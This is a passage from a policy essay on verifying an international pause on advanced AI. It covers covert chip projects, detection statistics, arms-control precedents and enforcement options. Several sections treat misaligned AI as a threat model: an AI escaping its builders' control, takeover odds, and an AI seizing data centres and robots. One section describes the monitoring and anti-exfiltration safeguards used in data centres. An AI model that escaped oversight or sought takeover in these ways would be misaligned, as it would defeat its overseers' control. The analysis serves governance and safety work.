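A covert project might also struggle to recruit. *Plan A* describes an alternative called Plan S, in which governments halt the development of more advanced AI. According to Hamamoto, computer scientists in that scenario come to regard AI research much as biologists regard human cloning. Fewer talented people work on it, and it advances at no more than a tenth of its earlier speed, even though covert projects appear in many places. Plan A would provide less of this protection because AI research would remain a respectable and very large profession. Under either plan, a state could replace some of the missing experts with AI systems it already had when the agreement began. This is partly why *Plan A* treats covert projects as a much greater concern if governments wait to sign until AI is already automating research.

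A state caught cheating would also stand to lose its legal AI. In the scenario, the United States and China place new data centres where the rival could reach them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each would probably lose the computers it had built abroad. China's agreed share of the world's compute is 20 percent, or 12 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, and it could lose much of that if it were caught hiding 500,000 more. In the first year of the agreement, when a state would be most tempted to hide chips, it would have far less to lose.

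### Losing control of a secret AI

A covert project that succeeded technically could still be a disaster for the state that ran it. The AI might pursue goals its makers did not intend (misalignment), and they might be unable to stop it.

Monitored data centres under *Plan A* have protections against this. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor each AI and report anything suspicious to people. Network connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and guards search everyone who enters or leaves. Teams of people and AI systems constantly test the security by trying to break it. A covert project could isolate its building and search its own staff, but it could not ask foreigners to check its work.

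A covert project would also have little computing power to spare for safety. According to Hamamoto, a supplement to the scenario estimates that an unrestrained race would devote about 500,000 H100-equivalents for one year to safety research, compared with 100 billion under *Plan A*. A covert project with 500,000 chips would have to use all of them for a year just to match the race. The supplement gives the race only a 25 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. That figure may be too pessimistic for a covert project, which, unlike a race, might progress slowly enough for its staff to notice problems. But they could use the extra time for safety only by accepting a greater risk of discovery.

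In the earlier example, one attempt in ten succeeded, and a state that valued success at 200 gained 3 on average from an attempt. Suppose the state also thought a successful project might escape its control, in which case it would lose 100 instead of gaining 200. If it put the chance of escape at 50 percent, it would lose 12 on average from an attempt. A 10 percent chance would be enough to remove the expected gain.

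Fear of losing control of an AI can discourage a state from starting a secret project, but it does not protect the state's rivals if it goes ahead. They may be no better off if the AI escapes than if it obeys the state that built it. A government deciding whether to sign should therefore count both outcomes as failures of the agreement, even though a rival that cheated would consider only an obedient AI a victory.

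### Leaders who are not afraid

This deterrent depends on what leaders believe about the danger. In the example, a leader who saw no risk of losing control would go ahead. The scenario's authors worked closely together, yet their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover in an unrestrained race range from 10 to 55 percent. Heads of government, who hear from generals and companies as well as safety researchers, may disagree much more.

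Fear may also be a weak deterrent for leaders who take the danger seriously. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant expects neither the United States nor China to want a covert project, because any government willing to sign such an agreement would be afraid of AI. Another replies that frightened governments would simply set the limit lower, and each would still gain by going a little beyond it. The second argument is stronger, because the total danger may have persuaded a government to sign, but only the danger added by cheating deters it from cheating. Suppose both governments think AI at the agreed limit carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and slightly stronger AI carries 1.5 percent. A cheater adds only half a percentage point of risk and gets all of the military benefit.

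The first participant answers that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them. They do, but a security establishment that plans for the worst case will not rely on it. For a leader who doubts the danger, the case against cheating has to rest on the chance of discovery, slow progress and the loss of legal AI. In the example, these are enough to deter a leader who values success at less than 170.

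### Better algorithms and leaked research

Hidden chips become more valuable as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, 500,000 chips could do as much after five years as 16 million could at the start. The AI Futures Project responds by trying to hold back algorithms instead of chips. A covert project can copy a published idea but not a data centre. Governments can also switch off a data centre if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm.

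Critics doubt that governments could slow algorithmic progress for long. One imagines an Indian company publishing a vague account of a method that makes its AI subtly smarter. Companies in Europe and the United States copy it before the American regulator has raised the matter. This critic thinks regulation could at most halve the speed of progress. If so, the compute needed might halve every two years, and the hidden chips, if none failed, would take ten years instead of five to match 16 million chips at the start. Chip failures would offset much of that gain, because only 54,000 chips would still work after ten years, and they would match about 1.7 million at the start.

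A related objection is that the project plans to make nearly all AI research public, so a covert team could read it. Publication would make cheating easier, but it would also give every other laboratory the same ideas, so the covert team would gain no lead from them. To get ahead, it would have to make its own discoveries and keep them secret, with far fewer chips than its competitors. This reply is weaker if laboratories withhold their best ideas, which they would have commercial reasons to do. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress will have to come from regulation, according to one of the podcast's makers.

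A large enough breakthrough in algorithms would defeat the argument. By one estimate, the human brain does the equivalent of a thousand trillion operations per second, roughly what a single H100 chip can do. If someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, 500,000 hidden chips could run about 500,000 human-level minds, and a few hundred chips in a university laboratory would be dangerous. Astral Codex Ten concedes that no agreement between countries that distrust each other could survive once academic hardware was enough to run dangerous AI. On this view, governments have decades at most before that point, and preventing it entirely might require authoritarian measures.

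### A long pause

The slow progress of a covert project is reassuring only if the agreement ends before the project finishes. In *Plan A*, the agreement begins in 2029 and the careful development of superintelligence resumes 11 years later, in 2040. *Plan A* estimates that a state hiding 1.5 percent of compute would need about that long. A longer pause would give such a state more time, and Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason for governments to achieve what they need within a decade or two. Another is that agreements tend to break down. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, barely lasted two years.

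The extra time also helps investigators. The scenario expresses high confidence that no covert project would remain by 2040, partly because it predicts reliable lie detectors and methods of monitoring AI that protect privacy. Without such technology, it still rates discovery as very likely, but with less confidence. Lie detectors would help investigators more than better satellites would, since inspectors could regularly question officials and engineers about secret projects. But the detectors would have to work on people trained to defeat them, and governments would have to let foreigners question their officials.

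### Cheating without trying to win

The calculations so far assume that a covert project aims for a decisive advantage. A state might have a more modest goal, such as holding its rival back while it narrows the gap, or having a head start if the agreement collapses. A small secret project could achieve either goal without building a superintelligence, so a low chance of gaining a decisive advantage would not deter such a state.

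A state that only wants to hold its rival back, however, has no need to cheat, because the agreement already does that. If rivals discovered a covert project, they would probably resume training, which is the opposite of what the state wanted. *Plan A* also lets laggards catch up openly. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier under the agreement, which gives China less reason to catch up in secret.

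Cheating for a head start is harder to rule out. With 500,000 chips working at one fourteenth of full speed, three years of secret research would produce about two and a half months of progress. Measured against the single laboratory with 20 million chips, the gain would be nearly six months, which is about the size of the American lead that MIRI estimated in 2025. A government that expected the agreement to fail might think that gain worth the risk. Its rivals could reduce the temptation by making the agreement look durable, and they could tolerate the remaining risk if they believed a six-month lead would erode.

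### One success may be enough

Governments would rarely accept a risk of permanent domination, even one below 10 percent. But that figure applies only if somebody makes an attempt. If the chance of an attempt is 30 percent and the chance that it succeeds is 10 percent, the overall risk is 3 percent. The risk is lower still if the low odds of success discourage attempts.

The second reply is that refusing to sign is also risky. The scenario's supplement gives *Plan A* a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 25 percent for an unrestrained race. Anyone who accepts those estimates should sign despite a 3 percent risk of a covert victory. A government that expected to win the race, and thought it carried only a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, should refuse. How much verification a government considers enough therefore depends partly on how dangerous it thinks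 AI is.

A secret AI would also need a way to turn intelligence into power. The participant who is less afraid of covert projects thinks it would probably have to build robots, drones and more chips, which other countries would notice and could attack. Having to build these things may be less of an obstacle under *Plan A*, because the world would already be full of data centres and robots that a smarter AI could try to take over.

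Those data centres would also help governments that had complied. After ten years, a project with 500,000 chips would have made about eight and a half months of full-speed progress, and its rivals could make that up in the same time by returning their chips to research. But the same chips would make a general collapse of the agreement more dangerous. According to AI Futures Project, Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls the compute it keeps out of research "dry tinder" because everyone could redirect it into a race if the rules broke down.

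### How many hidden chips would matter?

American officials in the Cold War accepted that they might miss violations too small to change the military balance. The same reasoning could apply to AI if a small enough number of hidden chips would not produce a decisive advantage before the agreement ended. The next table shows how many years a covert project would need to make two years of full-speed progress, again assuming that research goes twice as fast with four times the compute.

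| Chips working in secret | Share of 200 million | Years needed, compared with all research chips | Years needed, compared with one laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 63 | 28 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 28 | 13 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 16 | 7 |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 12 | 5 |
| 12 million | 6% | 6 | 3 |

If the agreement lasted ten years, hidden chips would become significant at between 800,000 and 4 million, depending on which comparison is right. The scenario's 500,000 chips are below that range, but the forecasters' median of 1.5 million is within it. This threshold would fall as algorithms improved. A tenfold improvement available from the start would lower it to between 80,000 and 400,000.

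The danger from hidden chips depends as much on what the other parties are allowed to do as on the number of chips. The AI Futures Project thinks 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage under *Plan A*, but might give it a significant one under a complete halt. If governments had stopped developing AI and dismantled the factories that make advanced chips, a covert project might by 2040 have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. Nobody else would have comparable AI, and rebuilding the factories could take 10 to 20 years. A supporter of dismantling replies that the hidden chips would wear out without replacements, and puts the chance that spies would find such a project at over 70 percent. The AI Futures Project says the answer is not obvious either way.

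An agreement signed today would have less room for error than one signed in the scenario's 2029. By one estimate, more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* equates with one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026. With about 20 million chips in the world and half of them doing research, the limit for a ten-year agreement would be about 400,000 chips even on the more generous comparison. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000, already exceeds that. But today's AI may be more than two years of full-speed progress from a decisive advantage, which would raise the limit.

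Hidden chips may not be the largest gap. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record what all their chips are doing, so that auditors can check how much goes to making AI more capable. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent when companies are trying to cheat. Across 200 million chips, an error of that size would cover 12 million, or 24 times as many as the covert project in the scenario. These chips would at least be in known buildings, where governments could switch them off. Inspectors would also have an easier job during a complete pause in training, because they would be checking that no training was taking place.

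## What happens when one side suspects the other?

Finding a covert project does not stop it. In January 1961 Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in an article called "After Detection—What?" that the debate over arms control paid too much attention to catching violators and too little to what would happen next. A government may accept a high risk of detection if it expects to talk the other parties out of responding, or to tolerate whatever they do.

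### Why governments let violations pass

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, explains why Iklé was pessimistic. A government that discovers a violation may have long-term policies that seem more important than reversing something that has already happened. Public anger fades quickly. International organisations can help keep up the pressure, but the violator can exploit their weaknesses. A serious response also costs money and may speed up the arms race that the agreement was supposed to slow.

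If a potential cheater knows that governments may not act on what inspectors find, good inspections lose much of their effect. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but only if the other side always responds. Suppose inspectors would find 80 percent of covert projects and governments would act on 40 percent of the findings. The chance of both is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 percent, which is just enough. If governments would act on only a quarter of the findings, even perfect inspectors could not deter the cheater.

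The kind of response also matters. Iklé's RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) considered world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. A cheater could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even," so Iklé doubted that restoration would deter much.

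Whether that is right depends on how much the cheater values the agreement. In Gan's example, a return to the race is already a punishment because it is worth much less than compliance. A state that valued the race as much as the agreement would lose nothing by trying to cheat, so the deterrence threshold would be 100 percent. To lower the threshold to 50 percent, the other side would have to make a detected cheater's loss, compared with complying, as large as the gain from successful cheating. Iklé therefore wanted governments to show in advance that they would accept higher military spending and a greater risk of an arms race to punish a violator.

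Roberts adds two difficulties that Iklé did not foresee. In an agreement with many members, a particular violation may not endanger most of them. Middle Eastern countries, for example, showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian countries showed little in Iraq's. Many American allies had also come to distrust American evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Some of this distrust was convenient for the allies, because disputing the evidence was easier than joining sanctions.

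### What does an alarm prove?

Allies can have good reason to hesitate, because an alarm may be much weaker evidence of cheating than it seems. Suppose 5 percent of states are cheating, and inspectors detect 80 percent of cheaters but also wrongly raise an alarm about 10 percent of compliant states. Out of 1,000 states, 40 of the 50 cheaters would set off an alarm, and so would 95 of the 950 compliant states. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, would be real.

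Inspectors can improve on this by checking again. The next table assumes that each further check is as accurate as the first and independent of it.

| Result so far | Cheaters | Honest states | Chance that the state is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One alarm | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Two alarms | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Three alarms | 25.6 | 0.95 | 96% |

A government that waits for three alarms before accusing another state will rarely accuse an honest one, but it will miss nearly half of the cheaters. It also gives the cheaters it does catch more time. If each check takes two months, the third result arrives four months after the first.

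Threats of sanctions or force are hard to justify after a single alarm, and therefore hard to believe. Suppose that ignoring a real covert project would do a government 100 units of harm, and that responding to a real one would stop it and do no harm. If there is a 30 percent chance that the project is real, the government should respond only if a mistaken response would do it less than about 42 units of harm. A request for an inspection is easily below that limit, but an air strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centre probably isn't. After a second alarm, the limit rises to about 337.

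False alarms also reduce the difference between how cheaters and honest states fare. If governments punished every state that set off an alarm, a cheater would face an 80 percent chance of punishment and an honest state a 10 percent chance, so cheating would add only 70 percentage points to the risk. An honest state checked once a year would have a 65 percent chance of being wrongly punished at least once in ten years, which would give it a reason not to sign.

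A government that saw a 50 percent chance that its rival was cheating should raise its estimate to 89 percent after one alarm, but an ally that started at 5 percent would reach only 30 percent and might refuse to support sanctions. A security establishment that plans for the worst case may want to act on either figure.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Clear evidence doesn't guarantee a quick response either. American intelligence discovered the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in July 1983, while it was still under construction. Its two main buildings were each about 150 metres long, and the taller one was 82 metres high (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, 2018). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. This one was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced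 north-east across Soviet territory.

The rule was meant to let each country see the other building a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned, years before the defence could work. Such a defence would have needed a network of these radars, and each took about five to seven years to build.

The United States raised the matter that autumn in the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent body the two governments had created in 1972 to discuss compliance. The commission had no judge and neither side could outvote the other, but it could settle technical questions when both wanted an answer. In 1978, for example, it agreed a statement on when air-defence radars could operate at missile-defence test ranges. It made no progress on Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet delegation said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and that nobody could judge its compliance until it was running. American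 analysts expected that to happen in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, so waiting would have meant letting the Soviets finish the radar. The commission's records were closed even to Congress, which Dewey criticised.

American agencies all agreed that the radar broke the treaty, but they disagreed about why the Soviets were building it. The CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar's main purpose was to detect and track missiles, and that it closed the last gap in the Soviet warning network. Defence Department officials thought the site was ideal for directing a nationwide missile defence. Members of Congress who visited in 1987 thought it was unsuitable for that, and argued that construction had not gone far enough to count as a violation.

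Former Soviet officials later gave a more ordinary explanation. A permitted site near Norilsk, in the far north, would have required building on permafrost in severe weather, without roads or railways. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) quotes two of them as saying that the choice came down to cost, and that nobody imagined the political trouble it would cause. According to these accounts, Soviet leaders knew that the inland site would violate the treaty but expected Washington to treat the violation as a technicality. As Iklé had warned, near-certain detection did not deter a government that expected a mild response.

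The American response to the Soviet radar was mild. In 1986 President Reagan stopped observing the limits of SALT II, which the United States had never ratified, but he promised not to deploy more missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union had. No American measure was aimed specifically at the radar. In March 1987 the administration called compliance with existing agreements an essential condition for new ones, but it signed the INF Treaty nine months later. The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed declaring the radar a "material breach", which could have led to the collapse of the ABM Treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, they argued that the United States had more to lose if the treaty ended, because the Soviets could then build a nationwide defence fairly quickly, while the United States had no forbidden project that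 it wanted to start.

Washington kept insisting that the Krasnoyarsk radar be dismantled. Moscow offered to stop work if the United States stopped modernising its own radars in Greenland and Britain, then to remove the equipment in return for a promise not to leave the treaty, and finally to turn the site into an international space centre. The Americans refused all three offers but were flexible about how the outcome would look. The U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* suggests letting the Soviets salvage part of their investment for other uses and issuing a joint statement on the treaty.

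In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, which he said was the size of the Egyptian pyramids, had been an open violation (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). By May 1990, almost seven years after the radar was discovered, workers had begun taking it down (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

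Koch and colleagues attribute the peaceful end of the Krasnoyarsk dispute to American persistence and Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West. It was the only one of the four disputes they studied that ended peacefully. The others concerned German rearmament after the First World War, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea's nuclear programme. They chose cases in which a country had cheated, so the comparison can't show how often countries are deterred from cheating.

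The United States could be patient because the unfinished radar was harmless and the Soviets had stopped work on it during the dispute. A covert AI project could continue while diplomats argued, and the response window in Gan's main example is never longer than 12 months.

### Responses proposed for AI

Nobody has tried any of the following responses against a state's AI project, so the entries in the table are rough judgements.

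| Response | Speed | Is the threat believable? | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Days, if agreed in advance | Yes | Exposure of secrets |
| Sanctions | Months or years | Partly | Lost trade, mostly recoverable |
| Resuming development | Months | If a race seems better than waiting | A race that neither side wanted |
| Sabotage | Hours or weeks, if prepared | Fairly, because it can be secret | Damage and possible retaliation |
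| Military strikes on AI infrastructure | Hours or days | If leaders fear AI more than war | Possibly war |
| Plan A's destruction of compute | Hours, if it works | Doubtful | Loss of much of both economies |

*Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) points out that challenge inspections can affect both the chance of detection and how much a cheater gains from evasion. For example, a state that expects that inspectors could arrive at short notice may have to keep its covert project small or spend more on hiding it, so it gains less even if they never come.

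Refusing an inspection is also some evidence of cheating. Suppose a first alarm has put the chance of cheating at 30 percent, and that 95 percent of cheaters would refuse an inspection, as would 20 percent of honest states, to protect military or commercial secrets. A refusal would then raise the chance of cheating to 67 percent. That would justify further pressure, but about a third of the states that refused would be innocent.

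Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. The evidence from North Korea is mixed. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said sanctions had been instrumental in persuading its leaders to accept American terms in the 1990s. But Koch and colleagues count North Korea among the failures, because its violations continued. Sanctions on AI would have a further weakness, because an embargo on chips would stop a state from expanding, but a covert project that already had its chips could carry on, and the state's legal AI industry would suffer first.

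The injured country can resume its own development without allies or proof that would convince them. In Gan's model, the threat to do so is believable only if a race is better for that country than continuing to wait. The threat also makes the agreement vulnerable to false alarms. Suppose both countries comply, each has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm every year, and any alarm restarts the race. The agreement then has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, chance of surviving ten years. Requiring a second, independent alarm would raise that to about 82 percent, but would somewhat delay the response.

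MIRI's draft agreement starts with diplomacy and sanctions but allows members to go as far as destroying a violator's AI infrastructure. MIRI argues that leaders who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone would see such an attack as self-defence and carry it out even at the risk of retaliation. That belief would make the threat credible, but it would also make a mistaken attack more likely. In the earlier calculation, a government that would lose 100 by ignoring a real covert project could accept losing up to 42 from a mistaken response. If ignoring the project would lose it 10,000, it could accept losing up to 4,200. It might therefore bomb a data centre after a single alarm, even though seven out of ten such alarms were false.

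Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence in 2025 that doesn't require an agreement. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, at first perhaps by secretly degrading its training runs and in the extreme case by attacking its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that this already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

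A threat of secret sabotage is more believable than a threat of an open strike, because the saboteur can deny responsibility and risks less. Sabotage could also be fast if intelligence agencies already had access to the target. But they have to know where the project is, so the threat works better against a large, visible project than a hidden one. Because the sabotage is secret, engineers may blame a failed training run on a software fault, and then their state learns nothing about its rival's resolve. They may also blame a rival for a real software fault. And a government could sabotage a compliant competitor for commercial advantage while claiming to enforce restraint.

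The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would place each country's new data centres where its rival could destroy them. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes how this "mutually assured compute destruction" would work. American chips would stop unless China kept sending them encrypted messages to continue, and Chinese chips would likewise depend on American messages. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy its rival's data centres. The data centres would be in third countries, so that either side could destroy them without attacking the other's homeland.

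Forethought doubts that this would be fast enough. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. One that would take a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A violator could also copy its model and research out of the data centres before they were destroyed, or prepare troops to defend the centres.

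The victim might also decide not to destroy its rival's data centres, for fear of losing its own in retaliation, as in nuclear deterrence. A violator that kept its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild, so both sides would have to destroy those as well, which by then would mean most of the physical economy. China would have a particular reason to hesitate. Under the plan, China has 20 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35 percent. Both also keep chips in storage that would survive, but these are divided according to the shares from before the deal, 8 percent for China and 80 percent for the United States. Destruction would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of the American total to a tenth.

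Forethought suggests a possible remedy: letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat believable because no human could reconsider, but a false alarm would be catastrophic. If such a system checked for violations once a day and made a false accusation only once in 10,000 checks, the chance of at least one false accusation over ten years would be about 31 percent.

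Avoiding the need for such a fast response would be safer. Governments could stop compute from growing and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms, which is the approach Forethought leans towards, but covert projects could copy those algorithms. The choice matters because, according to Friedman, the plan's own analysis puts the chance that the agreement will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent.

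### Who settles a dispute?

In July 2026 a critic of the AI Futures Project argued that *Plan A* is an incomplete deal. It specifies how governments would monitor each other's compute and how they could destroy it, but not how they would decide what it may be used for. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

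The critic objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does for trade. Governments would hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing what would happen between the first complaint and the destruction of the data centres. The critic also suspects that they would struggle to agree on a procedure, because one acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. Both might reject a procedure that gave other countries the deciding vote.

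One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had chosen well, but would welcome a better proposal and might work on one later. The author argued that open research and the threat to compute would significantly improve on the current situation even without a formal procedure. That may be true once an agreement exists, but the critic answered that the lack of structure makes governments less likely to sign one.

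The critic added that AI has no signal as clear as a missile launch. American and Russian radars can detect incoming missiles, and each country knows that the other can. The evidence of a dangerous advance in AI might instead be the judgement of a panel of experts who often disagree. Governments would then doubt that the threat of destruction would be carried out in response to a real danger, and worry more that it would be carried out for another reason. China might carry it out if its economy depended less on chips than America's did, or an unstable American president might do so on impulse.

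This criticism applies more to some rules than to others. Inspectors can count the chips in an unregistered cluster, but whether a new training method is too dangerous to use is a matter of opinion, and most disputes under *Plan A* would be like the second case. Negotiators could reserve the harshest responses for violations that inspectors can count and refer the rest to a standing commission. The Soviet–American commission settled some technical questions, but it could not make a government admit to a violation.

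An AI commission would also need deadlines. Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify likely violations and decide on their responses before signing, partly because a visible plan deters cheating. For AI, such a plan could require a disputed data centre to switch off its chips while inspectors investigate, much as the Soviets stopped work at Krasnoyarsk. This would prevent a cheater from using the dispute to gain time, though an honest operator would lose a few weeks of computing. It would work only at sites inspectors had already found, and both governments would have to let them in.

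## Can closer inspection give confidence without exposing secrets?

A government that is keeping an agreement can still have good reason to turn inspectors away. Inspectors checking whether a data centre is training a forbidden model may also learn what the armed forces use the centre for, how its engineers work and where it is easiest to attack. Gan's model of a pause includes each country's spending on inspectors and equipment but not the harm from lost secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, instead treat the cost of inspectors as negligible and the exposure of secrets as the main obstacle.

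A state can always prove that it is complying with an arms limit by giving its rival enough access, and Coe and Vaynman ask why states refuse to do so. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 percent of its output, and rivals could have saved much of that money by holding back together. Fear of secret cheating seems to explain why they rarely do.

### A minimum and a maximum

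In their model, one state may arm and the other monitors it. The monitoring state offers concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. Let λ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let S be the largest reward the monitoring state can offer, G the value of the new weapons compared with being caught, and k the cost of trying. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the other state complies if

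[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left-hand side is the reward that a cheater can expect to lose. The cheater loses the reward if its rival detects the project, or if the project succeeds, because everyone then learns of the new weapons. The right-hand side is what the cheater can expect to gain.

Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 20 percent chance of success in each period, monitoring must detect at least about 38 percent of attempts. If the chance is 30 percent, monitoring must detect at least 71 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Spies and satellites can sometimes meet it from outside, in which case the two states need no inspections.

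If states do need inspections, there is also a limit to how much inspectors can be allowed to learn, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. Inspectors learn things that would help their own country in a war or an arms race. If they learn too much, their government does better by using the information than by keeping the agreement. The other state expects this and refuses to let the inspectors in.

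Suppose the monitoring state would break the agreement once it had gained information worth more than 10, and every 10 percentage points of detection gave it information worth 2. Detection could then be at most 50 percent. Any level between 38 and 50 percent would work against the slower cheater, but no level would work against the faster one, because deterring it requires 71 percent. More sensitive secrets can also rule out an agreement. If every 10 points revealed information worth 3, the maximum would fall to 33 percent, which is too low to deter even the slower cheater. A government that demands 95 percent detection because it plans for the worst case makes an agreement even harder to reach.

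If inspections exposed nothing useful, there would be no maximum level of monitoring, and in this model the two states could always reach an agreement, even if one could quickly build a decisive weapon and the other could respond only slowly. With good enough monitoring, the slower state would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. The argument is weaker for a country that has stopped its own AI training, because it would lose time restarting.

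### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of a state that refused access without having weapons to hide. They draw on research by Gregory Koblentz. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used the teams' visits to contact coup plotters. Inspectors wanted to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security service that had concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same service guarded him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved places like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

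Many accounts hold that Saddam obstructed inspectors partly to look strong, usually adding that he wanted to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman argue that Koblentz's evidence contradicts the explanation about Iran. American officials generally took the refusals as a sign of hidden weapons. In the earlier example, a refused inspection raised the chance of cheating from 30 to 67 percent because only 20 percent of honest states would refuse. If 90 percent of honest states would refuse because they feared for their survival, the chance would rise only to 31 percent.

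Between the world wars, the great powers limited warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have watched for this, and the British and French both thought Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had worked. But Britain would not accept inspections of its own forces. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen how little there was, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

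The INF Treaty shows how governments can reduce the problem. After the United States gave up the idea of inspections anywhere at any time, it proposed to monitor only one production facility, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

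Soviet leaders had also changed their minds. They concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would be embarrassing but would not affect the balance of power. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman has since argued that political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure does not measure how much of the spending the fear of inspections caused. The great powers had other reasons to arm, and Germany and Japan later abandoned limits that needed no inspectors. There is also less evidence about Soviet motives than about American ones. But British, American and Iraqi officials all worried in private about what inspectors would see,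 so the worry was more than a negotiating tactic.

### Are AI data centres more like missiles or microbes?

Some technologies are much easier to inspect safely than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied how easily outsiders can tell the military uses of 24 technologies from their civilian uses, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each one. Inspectors need to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and they will see more that has nothing to do with the agreement when the technology is widely used.

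| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Weapons that attack satellites fall there, and the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit them, without success. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to damage it, so the Soviets wanted the limits to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspectors could have examined spacecraft before launch, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that this could reveal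 too much about other American uses of space. The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone too. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they build. Inspectors would then need to see less, but governments could respond only after the damage was done. This would not reassure a government that fears a breakout, since by then it might be too late.

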